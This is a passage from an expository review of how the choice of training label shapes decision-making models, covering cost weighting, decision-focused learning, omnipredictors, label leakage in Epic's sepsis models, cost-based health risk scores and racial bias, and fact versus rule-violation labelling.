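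Overfitting may account for some of it. The training set had about 64,000 images, and roughly 200 showed pneumonia. At a weighting of 99 to 1, those 200 images carry nearly a quarter of the total weight, and a network that relies so heavily on 200 images is likely to learn their quirks. Similarly, cats make up a tenth of CIFAR-10 but carry more than nine tenths of the weight.

Autor and colleagues discuss a related statistical argument, that unweighted estimates are more efficient when all the observations are equally noisy. They object that, if this were the explanation, unweighted training should win even without the adjustment, but the unadjusted predictions did worse than the weighted network. This objection seems hasty, because unadjusted predictions are optimized for a different target and could easily do worse on the weighted loss even if the network had learned more. Whichever explanation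 is right, the practical advice for a flexible classifier is to train it without weights and apply the costs afterwards.

Using the unweighted network also helps when the costs change, since the hospital only has to apply new cost weights to its output. A hospital with the weighted network can adapt too, by dividing out the old weights to recover the probabilities. The label "refer" doesn't allow this, because it permanently merges patients into one group. (Autor and colleagues show that some more complicated cost schemes, in which the penalty depends on which wrong label the network picks, merge cases in the same way.) But dividing out the weights cannot restore anything the network failed to learn because of them.

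### Training a forecaster on the decision it leads to

A separate body of research, decision-focused learning, recommends more or less the opposite. It began with forecasts that feed into an optimizer, such as a program that plans delivery routes from predicted travel times. Developers usually train the forecaster to be accurate and then pass its predictions to the optimizer. Elmachtoub and Grigas (2017), in *Smart "Predict, then Optimize"*, propose training the forecaster on the quality of the resulting route instead.

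Let c be the list of true travel times, ĉ the predicted ones, and w*(ĉ) the route that the optimizer picks when it sees the predictions. The loss is

loss = c · w*(ĉ) − c · w*(c)

which is the true time on the chosen route minus the true time on the best route. Suppose that two roads really take 20 and 25 minutes. A forecast of 40 and 60 is badly wrong but leads the driver onto the faster road, so its loss is zero. A forecast of 23 and 22 is within three minutes on both roads, but it sends the driver the slow way and costs five minutes.

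The labels here are still recorded travel times, so they are state labels. But the loss no longer requires the network's outputs to be in minutes, since multiplying every predicted time by ten would leave the loss unchanged.

Elmachtoub and Grigas illustrate this with 20 observations of two roads. Each road's cost is a curved function of a single feature, but the forecaster can fit only straight lines. Ordinary least squares, which minimizes the squared errors, produces lines that follow the data closely but cross in the wrong place, so drivers take the wrong road over a range of feature values. The lines that minimize the decision loss fit the data very poorly, but they cross where the true costs do, and all 20 decisions are correct.

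This loss stays flat as the predictions change, then jumps when the optimizer switches routes, so gradient descent usually has no slope to follow. Elmachtoub and Grigas therefore train on a substitute, SPO+, which is never lower than the true loss and has a usable slope. They prove that under certain conditions (chiefly that the true costs scatter symmetrically around their average), minimizing SPO+ leads to the best decisions if the data is unlimited and the forecaster can take any form. They point out that least squares does too, so SPO+ can only have an advantage when the data or the model is limited.

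Their simulations support this. They generated travel costs for the 40 roads of a small grid from five features, using relationships that ranged from straight lines to eighth-degree curves. The main methods could fit only straight lines. When the true relationship was straight or only slightly curved, SPO+ and least squares did about equally well, with least squares slightly better when the data were noisy. As the curves grew steeper, SPO+ generally did better. The only other method that matched it was random forests, which averages many decision trees and was trained for accuracy alone, and it did so only with the largest training set of 5,000 examples. Accounting for the decision in training therefore gave little or no advantage when a model could fit the curves and had enough data to do so.

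### Shortages at 100 times the cost of a surplus

The best-known experiment on real data is in *Task-based End-to-end Model Learning in Stochastic Optimization* (Donti, Amos and Kolter, 2017). A grid operator has to schedule electricity generation for each of the next 24 hours before knowing the demand. The experiment set a penalty of 50 for each unit of shortage and 0.5 for each unit of surplus, added a penalty on the square of any mismatch, and limited how fast output could change from hour to hour. A neural network forecast demand from the previous day's load, the temperature and the calendar. The researchers trained it on seven years of records and tested it on the following 21 months.

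They compared three versions of the network. The first was trained only for accuracy. The second gave extra weight to the training days on which errors had proved costly. The third started as the first network, and the researchers then adjusted it to reduce the cost of the schedule its forecasts produced, by calculating how a small change in a forecast would change the optimizer's schedule. The first network made the most accurate forecasts, but the third network's schedules cost 38.6% less than the first's and 8.6% less than the second's. The second network's results varied widely between runs.

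The cost ratio is 100 to 1, nearly the same as in the pneumonia study, but here training on the costs worked very well. This is probably because the two models output different things. Autor and colleagues' classifier gives a probability for every label, and the best decision can be worked out from those probabilities whatever the costs are. Donti and colleagues' forecaster gives an average demand for each hour, with a bell curve of fixed width around it. If one ignores the squared penalty and the limit on changes, the best schedule under these costs is the level that demand exceeds only 1% of the time. That level depends on the far end of the distribution, which a fixed bell curve describes poorly. The researchers knew this but used one because it is common practice and keeps the calculations manageable. Training on the costs lets the network shift its forecasts to compensate. A model that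 forecast the whole distribution might have achieved much of the same improvement without training on the costs, but the experiment did not include one.

The researchers' artificial inventory problem supports this reading. A company must decide how much stock to order when demand depends on some observed features. Fitting the model to the data in the usual way worked best when demand followed a simple formula and the model had the same form. When the formula was too complicated for the simple model to express, training that model on the cost of the orders did much better than the usual fit.

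This experiment also included a network that set the order size directly from the features, without a forecast, and was trained on what each order would have cost. This network, the closest example here to learning the action alone, did worse than the forecaster trained on costs. Donti and colleagues attribute this to its needing more data, because it was not given the relationship between demand and cost. On the electricity problem, a network of this kind could not learn to stay within the limit on hourly changes. Both comparisons favour keeping a model of the state in the system, even when the decision shapes how that model is trained.

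In a final experiment on charging and discharging a large battery as prices changed, the cost-trained network did better on average at all four settings, but the differences were not statistically significant.

### When the model is good enough, and when the costs move

Later theoretical work shows fairly precisely when training on the decision helps. *Estimate-Then-Optimize versus Integrated-Estimation-Optimization versus Sample Average Approximation* (2023) proves that fitting the data first and optimizing afterwards gives better decisions when there is enough data and the family of models includes the truth. If the family leaves out the truth, training on the decision gives better results. Elmachtoub, Lam and colleagues (2025), in *Dissecting the Impact of Model Misspecification in Data-Driven Optimization*, add that fitting first can also do better when the model is only slightly wrong.

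The reason resembles Autor and colleagues' argument about incentives. Liu (2026) explains in *Decision-Focused Learning* that turning a prediction into a decision, and then into a cost, filters out much of the information in the data. This helps a model that cannot fit everything, because it directs the model's limited capacity to cases where the decision is close, but it wastes data if the model could have fitted everything. For example, if a trip takes ten minutes longer than predicted, a forecaster trained for accuracy learns from the error, while one trained on decisions learns from it only if the longer time would have changed the route.

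Lee, Jin and Lee (2026), in *Decision-Focused Learning via Tangent-Space Projection of Prediction Error*, show that under standard conditions, the training signal for the decision is the ordinary prediction error after the filter removes the components that the constraints on the decision make irrelevant. For example, an investor's holdings might have to add up to 100% of her money. Raising the predicted return on every asset by two percentage points would not change what she buys, so the filter removes that error. If she is later allowed to keep some money in cash, the general level of returns will matter, but the forecasting model will not have been trained to predict it.

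Liu's example shows the same danger when a cost changes. A driver chooses between a road that always costs 1 and another whose cost depends on the conditions. A straight-line forecaster trained on the decision predicts the second road's cost accurately when it is near 1, but may be wildly wrong elsewhere. If a toll raises the first road's cost to 2, the choice depends on forecasts near 2, which training did nothing to make accurate. A forecaster trained on accuracy would have led to a worse choice before the toll, but might well lead to a better one afterward.

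There is little direct evidence on how often this happens. In *Online Decision-Focused Learning*, Capitaine, Haddouche and colleagues (2025) observe that existing studies assume an objective that stays the same over time. Their method keeps retraining as the objective and the data change, and it beat two standard benchmarks on a problem of choosing items to fit a limited capacity. But retraining requires fresh data, and someone has to notice the change. Lee and colleagues report that their method kept its advantage when they changed the constraints after training, but they did not change the cost structure. Their result is therefore more reassuring for a grid operator who faces a new limit on output than for one whose penalty for shortages has doubled.

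### One predictor for many losses

If the costs of errors are going to change, it would be better to have one predictor that works for all of them. *Le Cam meets LeCun* (van Rooyen and Williamson, 2014) states a classical theorem that one source of evidence is at least as good as another for every possible loss exactly when the second is equivalent to the first with noise added or detail removed. A referral computed from a disease grade is the grade with detail removed, so the grade is at least as useful for any decision. But the theorem applies to evidence that is already available, and a model with limited data may never learn to predict the grade properly.

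Gopalan, Kalai and colleagues took up the limited case in *Omnipredictors* (2021). They fix the outcome to predict, such as whether a patient has pneumonia, along with a set of losses and a set of comparison rules, such as all straight-line formulas of a certain size. An omnipredictor is a single predictor p that can match the best comparison rule for any loss in the set, after a simple adjustment. Written out, for every loss ℓ there is an adjustment k such that

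average of ℓ(y, k(p(x))) ≤ average of ℓ(y, c(x)) + ε

for every comparison rule c, where x is the input, y the outcome and ε a small allowance for error. The adjustment looks only at the predicted probability, and picks whatever action would be best if that probability were true. It needs no new data.

Calibration alone does not achieve this. A predictor that gives every patient a 0.3% chance of pneumonia, when 0.3% of patients have it, is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help a doctor decide whom to treat. Gopalan and colleagues show that a stronger condition called multicalibration is enough, at least for losses that are convex and don't change too abruptly. Roughly, multicalibration requires that among patients with the same predicted probability, none of the comparison rules can pick out those more likely to be ill. If one of these rules, such as a linear formula in age and temperature,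 can do so, training must continue.

The result weakens the case for decision-focused learning but does not remove it. Decision-focused learning does best when the model is too simple, and an omnipredictor would match the best simple model for each loss without knowing the loss in advance. But the omnipredictor is usually more complicated than the rules it competes with, because it has to combine many of them, and a designer who can use such a complicated model is no longer in the situation where decision-focused learning does best. The guarantee also covers only a single yes-or-no outcome, whereas the grid operator needs 24 related quantities at once. It assumes that new patients resemble the old ones, and it covers changes in the costs but not in the outcome to be predicted.

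### Giving a language model the costs along with the question

A language model can instead be given the costs as part of its input. In *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (October 2026), Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues trained small models to give a probability and then an action that follows from it. In one example, a student has passed none of his courses and the model must decide whether to offer academic support. Unnecessary support costs 100 and a missed dropout costs 1,000, so the model should offer support if it puts the chance of dropping out at about 9% or more.

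The researchers wrote up 200 such cases from 20 public datasets, on subjects including finance, medicine and equipment failure. They first asked each model for the probability without mentioning any decision, and averaged five answers. Then they presented the same case with one of five pairs of costs, in one of eight framings. A framing could, for example, describe the choice as buying insurance, placing a bet, or taking a sure payment instead of an uncertain one, but the correct threshold depended only on the costs.

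Before training, when six models with 2 to 12 billion parameters answered directly, between a quarter and a half of their actions contradicted the probability they had just given. Mentioning the payoffs also shifted the probabilities by roughly 16 to 24 percentage points beyond random variation, although the evidence was identical.

For the training examples, the researchers paired each model's original probability with the action it implied under the stated costs. This label prescribes an action, but unlike "refer", it does not hide the decision context, because the costs appear in the question and vary between examples. The probability describes a state only as the model sees it, since the actual outcomes were never training targets. The training therefore teaches a model to choose actions consistent with its probabilities. A model can score perfectly while being wrong about which students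 drop out.

Some models learned to answer directly and others to write out the calculation first. Direct training reduced contradictions in all six models, and the improvement carried over almost completely to subjects not seen in training, but less well to new framings. When the researchers held out a whole family of framings, such as both the bet and the trade, direct answers still contradicted the stated probability 16% to 43% of the time. Keeping one framing from the family in training helped.

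Writing out the calculation gave better results overall. Three of the larger models made fewer than 2% errors on familiar framings. On unfamiliar families, however, three models did worse than they had before training, when the researchers had simply asked them to reason step by step. So part of what the models learned was how to handle particular kinds of wording. (The researchers held out subjects and framings but not cost ratios, so the study does not show how well the models would cope with, say, 50 to 1.)

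The stability of the probabilities followed the reverse pattern. After direct training, the probabilities shifted very little under new framings, but they shifted two to three times as much on new subjects as on familiar ones. This suggests that the models had learned two partly separate skills, which could not have been told apart by testing final actions alone.

Yamin and colleagues also replaced one or both costs in half of the questions with an irrelevant sentence of the same length, such as one about how long the intervention takes. The right response to these questions is to give the probability, name what is missing and decline to decide. Untrained models answering directly correctly identified which costs were present or missing in 11% to 43% of cases, compared with 85% to 99.7% for models trained to answer directly. But on complete questions, these trained models contradicted their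 own probabilities 12% to 27% of the time, more often than models trained on complete questions alone.

To fix this, the researchers split the work between two trained models. The first gives the probability and checks whether all the costs are present. If they are, it passes the question to the second, which was trained only on complete decisions. The pair got both parts right in 88% to 99% of cases for five of the six models, and came within two points of the single model for the sixth.

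## Sepsis alerts and health spending: labels taken from what hospitals did

In most of the medical cases so far, experts looked at images and recorded what they saw. The developers of two systems widely used in the United States instead took their labels from hospital records of what staff ordered, gave and billed for. One system warns of sepsis, and the other selects patients for extra care.

Sepsis is life-threatening organ damage caused by the body's own response to an infection. It accounts for about 1.7 million adult hospital stays a year in the United States, and each hour's delay in treatment is associated with a 4% rise in mortality, according to research cited in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026). An early warning would therefore be valuable, but the first symptoms are vague. There is also no validated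 standard test, as *Accuracy of the Epic Sepsis Prediction Model in a Regional Health System* (Bennett, Russell and colleagues, 2019) notes. Doctors often can't be sure that a patient had sepsis until afterwards, and even then they may not know when it began.

Researchers and regulators have therefore written definitions that a computer can apply to hospital records. Dutta and colleagues applied three of them to the same 198,494 hospital visits:

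| Definition | Main use | When sepsis begins | Cases found | Median time from arrival to onset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3 | Research | First culture or antibiotic | 5,832 | 4.1 hours |
| SEP-1 | Reporting on hospital quality | Signs of inflammation together with organ dysfunction | 2,366 | 5.8 hours |
| Adult Sepsis Event | Public health surveillance | First culture, antibiotic or organ dysfunction | 3,881 | 1.7 hours |

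Doctors order a culture, a test that tries to grow microbes from blood or another fluid, when they suspect an infection. Sepsis-3 yields more than twice as many cases as SEP-1, and it dates them from something the staff did. SEP-1 dates cases from the patient's vital signs and test results, although a test result exists only if someone ordered the test.

### How Epic labelled sepsis for its first model

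Epic Systems makes the medical-records software that covers about half of patients in the United States, and hundreds of hospitals adopted its first sepsis model. The model is a logistic regression, which adds up weighted inputs and converts the total into a probability. It scores each patient from 0 to 100 every 15 to 20 minutes. Bennett and colleagues, one of whom worked at Epic, list its inputs as demographic details, chronic illnesses, vital signs, laboratory results, medications and procedures. The medications include antibiotics, so some of the inputs were doctors' decisions.

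Karandeep Singh, a physician and researcher who helped to evaluate Epic's sepsis prediction model, explains in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* how Epic defined sepsis. Epic counted a patient as having sepsis if the hospital had billed for it, and set the time of onset at the moment a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics or laboratory tests. In Singh's words, the model predicted "sepsis that was recognized by clinicians at the time it was recognized by clinicians". The NHLBI, the US government's institute for heart, lung and blood research, likewise describes Epic's definition as based on sepsis-related treatment and care.

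*External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) gives a different account, in which Epic classified patients by their lactic acid values. But for this it cites a paper by Bennett and colleagues that does not describe the training label. Singh's account is more detailed and fits the institute's, so it is probably right.

Both parts of the label are recorded actions. Hospitals and departments bill differently, so the same illness can produce a sepsis code in one place and not in another. If a doctor takes six hours to notice a case, the label puts its onset six hours late. Singh disagreed with Epic's definition but did not accuse the company of a mistake in its analysis. Epic's spokesperson told Becker's Hospital Review, in *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm* (2022), that the Sepsis-3 definition did not exist when the company developed its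 first model.

### How a model can repeat a doctor's suspicion

Suppose a doctor sees a feverish patient at 2:00, suspects sepsis, and orders antibiotics and a blood culture. At 2:20 the model recalculates its score, which rises because antibiotic orders in the electronic record are among its inputs. At 3:00 a blood test shows that the patient's kidneys are failing, and the patient now meets the criteria for sepsis. An evaluation that compares the score with the time of onset will count this as a correct warning 40 minutes ahead, but the doctor already suspected sepsis 20 minutes before the alert and learned nothing from it.

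A model that only detects whether doctors have ordered antibiotics can score well. In a hypothetical group of 100 patients, 10 develop sepsis. Doctors order antibiotics for 8 of the 10 and for 9 of the other 90. A model that scores patients 1 if they have an antibiotic order and 0 if they don't has an AUROC of 0.85, if ties count as half. Before doctors have placed any orders, the model scores every patient 0, and its AUROC is 0.5.

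Researchers call this label leakage. The model's inputs contain information about the answer that is missing or useless when someone needs the prediction. Jenna Wiens, who studied the Epic model, suspects in the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection may be cribbing doctors' suspicions* that some of its data encodes, "perhaps unintentionally, clinician suspicion".

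The effect of the orders depends on whether they appear in the label, the inputs, or both. If Epic had kept them in the label but removed them from the inputs, the model would have had to learn how patients look shortly before a doctor becomes suspicious, which could be useful to a slower or busier doctor. If the orders had been only among the inputs, and an expert panel had supplied the labels, the model would still have relied on the orders, because a doctor's suspicion is good evidence of sepsis. So a state label alone does not prevent leakage. The model has the most to gain from copying the orders when they are in both places, but how much also depends on which hours of each stay the developer uses for training, and it can't copy them at all if the training data stops before the first order.

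### What the first model knew before treatment began

Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, measured how much of the model's accuracy came from the hours after doctors acted. They used 77,582 stays at the University of Michigan's medical centre, 3,766 of them with sepsis, and defined sepsis by the criteria for either public health surveillance or SEP-1. They treated an order for antibiotics, intravenous fluids, a blood culture or a test for lactate, an acid that can build up in the blood when the circulation fails, as a sign that someone suspected sepsis. In 85% of the sepsis cases, at least one of these orders came before the patient met the criteria.

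For each stay, the researchers took the highest score up to a cut-off time, then moved the cut-off earlier. The hospital sent alerts at a score of 6 or more, and the last two columns use that threshold:

| Predictions counted | AUROC | Sepsis cases flagged | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
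| Before the criteria and any sign of treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The middle row shows the usual way to test such a model, which excludes everything after onset but still includes the hours between the doctor's first order and the official onset. Without those hours, the model did no better than guessing. The AUROC fell most, to 0.53, when the researchers cut off the data at the first blood culture, the order that most clearly shows a suspicion of infection. It barely changed, at 0.61, when they cut off the data at the first order for fluids.

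Copying orders probably does not explain the whole fall. Earlier predictions are harder in any case, because less is known about the patient. Patients with sepsis had a median of 22 clinical orders on file at the first sign of treatment and 79 when they met the criteria. To allow for this, Kamran and colleagues built a simple model that used no orders, only vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits. Its AUROC also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51. That is a loss of 0.09, compared with 0.15 for Epic's model, so more than half of the drop might have occurred even if Epic's model had ignored orders. (Nurses' scores can also reflect suspicion, which would make the simple model a less than perfect comparison.)

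Using each patient's highest score probably also contributed. Patients with sepsis stayed a median of 268 hours and the others 86, so when every prediction counts, the sepsis patients have about three times as many chances to reach a high score. This would inflate the 0.87. When only predictions before the first order count, the sepsis patients have far fewer chances than someone who spends days in hospital without an order. This may be why the last figure is slightly below 0.5, which would otherwise mean that future sepsis patients looked healthier than the rest.

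Other studies support the main conclusion without relying on this calculation. In five Colorado hospitals, Bennett and colleagues found that the score passed their threshold a median of 7 hours after staff had drawn blood for the first lactate test. The model was not running in the emergency departments, which may account for some of the delay. Ostermayer and colleagues reported a median warning time of 0 minutes in two Texas emergency departments. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021), an earlier Michigan study, found that of 2,552 patients with sepsis, the model identified only 183 who had not received timely antibiotics, the group for whom an alert could have made the most difference. It missed 1,709 of the patients with sepsis, while raising alerts on 18% of all stays.

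TechTarget reported that an Epic spokesperson responded to that study by saying that doctors recognise many septic patients themselves and that the model is meant to find the harder cases. The label was badly suited to that aim, because a hospital may never have billed for sepsis that nobody recognised. The training data would then have listed the patient as not having sepsis.

### A new label that still contains orders

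Epic released a second version in 2022 and changed the label to Sepsis-3. By August 2025, 95 healthcare organisations were using the new model and more than 100 still had the old one (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026, *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*).

Half of the Sepsis-3 label describes the patient's state, and the other half, as Wong and colleagues applied it, depends on what hospital staff did. The patient must have organ dysfunction, defined as a change of at least two points on a standard scale of organ function, and a suspected infection at around the same time. Wong and colleagues identified suspected infection from records of a culture and at least two doses of antibiotics. As they acknowledge, this leaves out anyone with sepsis who never received that treatment. A model trained with the same rule would learn to give such patients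 low scores.

The new model is nevertheless much better than the old one. Wong and colleagues tested both on 227,091 visits at four health systems. Before the onset of Sepsis-3, the first model's AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 across the four. The second model did better at every site, and moving the cut-off back to the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture made little difference:

| Health system | Second model, before Sepsis-3 onset | Second model, before onset and any such order |
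|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 0.80 |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 0.82 |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 0.90 |

Dutta and colleagues ran the second model at nine hospitals in and around Boston without showing its scores to the staff. They had trained it on about 250,000 earlier visits to the same health system. Its AUROC for Sepsis-3 was 0.89, and it did not fall when they excluded predictions made after an order for antibiotics or blood cultures.

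For Sepsis-3, the apparent contrast with what Kamran and colleagues found means little, because the test had almost nothing to remove. Dutta and colleagues dated onset from the first culture or antibiotic, and their ordinary evaluation already stopped there, so the test could not have shown that the model failed to recognise sick patients earlier. SEP-1 gives a better test because its onset depends on vital signs and laboratory results. Under that definition the AUROC was higher, at 0.94, and it fell only slightly when the researchers removed the later predictions. So the second model does seem to recognise sick patients before doctors order antibiotics.

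The effect of lactate test orders is harder to interpret. When Dutta and colleagues kept only predictions made before the first order, the AUROC for Sepsis-3 fell from 0.89 to 0.75. This may be because the model relies on doctors' suspicion of sepsis, and a lactate order is often the earliest sign of that suspicion. It may also be because the mix of patients being compared changed. A second measure, which summarises the share of alerts that are correct, rose from 0.24 to 0.38, and it tends to rise when sepsis is more common among those patients. If the filter left mainly patients who had a lactate test at some point, it would have removed most of the people with minor complaints, who are easy to rank below a septic patient. The AUROC would then fall even if the model never used the orders.

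Two other figures support this second explanation. Among patients admitted through the emergency department, who are also sicker than average, the AUROC was 0.75 without any filter for orders. When Wong and colleagues moved the cut-off to the first lactate order but kept the other patients in the comparison, the AUROC fell by no more than 0.02 at any site. Settling the matter would still require a direct check of which patients the filter removed.

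### Why the label cannot take the credit

We can't tell whether the more faithful label improved the model's results, because Epic made other changes at the same time. It replaced the logistic regression with gradient-boosted trees, a method that adds up many small decision trees and can pick up combinations of symptoms that a weighted sum misses. It began training the model on each hospital's own records. According to company documents described in STAT's *Epic overhauls popular sepsis algorithm criticized for faulty alarms*, Epic also reduced the model's reliance on antibiotic orders, though Dutta and colleagues still list medications among the inputs. Any of these changes could have improved the results, and neither of the 2026 studies tested the new model with the old label to isolate the label's effect.

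The new model also had an advantage in the head-to-head comparison, because Wong and colleagues judged both versions by Sepsis-3, the definition that only the new model was trained on. Its high AUROC under SEP-1 in Boston suggests that this was not the main reason for its success.

Local training makes the role of the label harder to judge because it adapts the model to each hospital's doctors as well as its patients. The cultures and antibiotics that doctors order help determine which patients count as septic. To catch 60% of cases, Wong and colleagues had to set the threshold at 14 in Michigan and at 37 at Emory. Differences between the patients may explain much of that gap. But if doctors at one hospital order cultures more readily than doctors at another, locally trained models will learn that difference as well as any difference in illness.

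The model's alerts may then change those habits. An alert can prompt a doctor to order a culture and antibiotics, and those orders can complete the criteria for Sepsis-3, so the alert can help produce the label it predicted. Wong and colleagues raise this concern about their own study, in which staff could see the new model's alerts. They found no significant change in the rate of sepsis after the switch to the new model, which is reassuring, though the hospitals had already been using alerts from the old one. The Boston study avoids the problem because nobody there saw the scores.

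Neither study shows that the alerts help patients. In Boston, the threshold that best balanced missed cases against false alarms caught 82% of Sepsis-3 cases, a median of 3.4 hours before onset. It also flagged about a fifth of all visits, and only 11% of those flagged had sepsis, so a doctor would have to assess about nine flagged patients to find one case.

### When the official onset comes too late

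A sepsis onset time based on organ failure may be accurate and still be a poor guide to when to start treatment. In *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment times* (2025), Weissman, Hubbard and colleagues gave 153 clinicians at three medical centres written descriptions of eight real sepsis cases and asked when they would start antibiotics. On average, the clinicians chose a time 7.0 hours before onset as defined by Sepsis-3. Most evaluations would count an alert three hours before onset as early, even though it would come four hours after the clinicians' average chosen time.

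Weissman and colleagues make the best argument in this area for a label closer to the decision. They conclude that developers should predict outcomes that match what doctors have to decide at the bedside. Their survey also shows how developers might get such a label, by asking doctors which actions they judge right instead of using the actions hospitals recorded. This keeps delays caused by a busy ward or a slow pharmacy out of the label.

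The survey is a limited guide to labelling, however, because all eight descriptions came from patients who turned out to have sepsis. It does not show how many other patients the same clinicians would have treated just as early. Unnecessary antibiotics do harm, and a label that rewarded early treatment without counting that harm would produce even more false alarms. The size of the gap also depends on how one dates Sepsis-3. Ostermayer and colleagues dated it from when the organ score worsened. *Improved Interpretability Without Performance Reduction in a Sepsis Prediction Risk Score* describes another model, for which the date was the first order for a culture or antibiotics, which will often come earlier.

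Despite this gap, developers can keep state labels and still get a warning before the event, by training a model to predict whether the patient will meet the criteria within, say, the next 12 hours. Wong and colleagues tested the second Epic model in this way and found AUROCs between 0.75 and 0.85. Developers could also label an earlier state. Antibiotics treat the infection, which is present before the organs begin to fail, so a label for "serious bacterial infection" might suit the treatment decision better than one for sepsis. Someone would have to establish that state without relying on the treating doctor's orders, perhaps by having experts review the whole record afterwards, an expense that labels based on recorded actions avoid.

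### Spending as a stand-in for illness

A patient's medical spending depends on every decision about her care in a year, not just the few during one hospital stay that determine a sepsis label built from orders. Spending rises when she makes an appointment, a doctor refers her to a specialist, or a surgeon decides to operate. Health systems have used spending as a measure of who needs help because it is easy to find in insurance records and sick people cost more on average.

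In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues studied a commercial algorithm of this kind. Hospitals used it to choose patients for programmes that give people with complex illnesses extra attention from nurses and easier access to appointments. The algorithm used a year of insurance claims to predict how much each patient would cost the following year. It did not use race as an input. The researchers obtained the scores, diagnoses and test results of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large teaching hospital.

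The programme automatically considered patients with scores above the 97th percentile. At that score, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients 3.8. Black patients also had worse blood pressure and more severe diabetes than white patients with the same score. The researchers estimated that closing this gap in health would raise the Black share of patients above the cut-off from 17.7% to 46.5%.

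The algorithm predicted its label, cost, well. Black and white patients with the same score went on to cost about the same amount. But among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less. Obermeyer and colleagues point to practical barriers such as transport and time off work, and to differences in how doctors treat Black patients and how much those patients trust them. A health system that tested the algorithm only against spending would have found nothing wrong, and lowering the threshold would have admitted more patients without correcting the distorted ranking.

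This study, unlike the ones on sepsis, changed the label and kept the rest fixed. The researchers trained three new models on the same patients with the same inputs. One predicted total costs, one predicted "avoidable" costs from emergency visits and hospital stays, and one predicted the number of active chronic conditions. They then looked at the 3% of patients whom each model ranked highest:

| Training label | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
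|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.6% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Each model is best at finding what it was trained to predict. But the differences in the first three columns are modest, while the share of Black patients nearly doubles from the top row to the bottom. The model trained on illness found almost as much of the avoidable spending as the one trained on total costs, so a hospital that wanted the programme to prevent emergencies would have lost very little by switching to the health label.

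The middle row shows that a rule against all labels based on recorded actions would be too simple, because some actions follow the patient's condition more closely than others. Avoidable costs are still bills for things hospitals did, yet that label selected 50% more Black patients than total costs did. Planned operations and specialist visits depend heavily on access to a doctor and on the doctor's judgment, while a patient in an emergency is more likely to get care whatever her circumstances.

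The algorithm's manufacturer repeated the main analysis on about 3.7 million patients nationwide and found the same bias. It then worked with the researchers to try a label that combined predicted health with predicted cost. With this label, the excess of chronic conditions among Black patients at equal scores fell by 84%.

A count of chronic conditions is also an imperfect label, because it includes only conditions that a doctor has diagnosed. If Black patients see doctors less often, the count will miss some of their illnesses. Pierson, Cutler and colleagues (2021) examined a related problem in *An algorithmic approach to reducing unexplained pain disparities in underserved populations*. Black patients with knee arthritis report more pain than white patients, and radiologists' severity grades for their X-rays accounted for only 9% of the difference. The researchers trained a network to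 predict patients' own reports of pain from the same kind of X-ray, and its predictions accounted for 43%. The X-rays evidently held information about pain that the standard grades left out. Both the grades and the pain reports described the patient's state, but the network found this information because it was trained on the reports.

Adding more inputs does not reliably make up for a poor label, and it can make matters worse. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024) show why in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*. Suppose that people who live near a hospital use it more but are slightly healthier than those who live far away. Adding each patient's distance from the hospital would improve a prediction of spending, because people nearby spend more. But it would also raise their scores and lower the scores of the sicker people farther away. The paper's rule is to leave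 out an input if, after accounting for the other inputs, its association with the recorded label is in the opposite direction from its association with the outcome that matters. Applying the rule requires at least some data on that outcome, so a hospital with only billing data could not tell which inputs to drop.

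## Dress codes and online comments: labelling facts or rule violations

Hospital records show what staff did, including their delays and habits. A developer can avoid those by using a judged action instead, which means asking annotators for a verdict, such as whether an outfit breaks a school's dress code. But if the dress code is written down, verdicts seem unnecessary. Annotators could report what is in the photograph, such as short shorts or a printed T-shirt, and a program could apply the code to produce a prescribed action. One might expect the program's results to match the verdicts.

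*Judging facts, judging norms* (Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues, 2023) shows that people's labels imply more rule violations when they report only facts than when they judge whether a rule has been broken. The researchers suspect that developers routinely train systems on factual labels and then use them to judge violations. Their examples include a dress-code checker for construction sites, filters for toxic comments, and software that monitors students during online exams.

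### Four rules with three forbidden features each

The researchers wrote four simple rules, modelled on real ones. An item breaks a rule if it has any one of three features:

| Setting | Forbidden features |
|---|---|
| Clothing at school or work | High skin exposure; text or images; short shorts or a short skirt |
| School meals | High sugar content; a lot of fried food; less than a full serving of fruit and vegetables |
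| Dogs in an apartment building | Large; not well groomed; appears aggressive |
| Comments on a forum | Negative remarks about race, religion or similar traits; threats; obscene language |

The researchers gathered 2,000 photographs or comments for each rule, chosen because at least one feature was arguably present. They recruited 3,373 people through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, and 20 of them labelled each item in each condition. One group, which never saw the rule, said whether each of the three features was present, and the researchers counted any yes as a violation. The other group read the rule, said whether the item broke it, and then marked the features that justified their answer.

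The computed violations were more frequent in all four settings. The share of people whose answers amounted to a violation was 15 to 20 percentage points higher for meals and dogs, and less than 8 points higher for clothing and comments. When Balagopalan and colleagues tested each item separately, the two groups differed significantly on 3.5% of the comments and 37.8% of the meals, with clothing and dogs in between. Among meals on which the fact-reporters disagreed substantially with one another, the figure was 63%.

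The 3.5% for comments is weak evidence because chance alone could produce about that many differences at the 5% significance level used. The average shift for comments was significant but small. The strong results are for meals and dogs.

### Giving the benefit of the doubt

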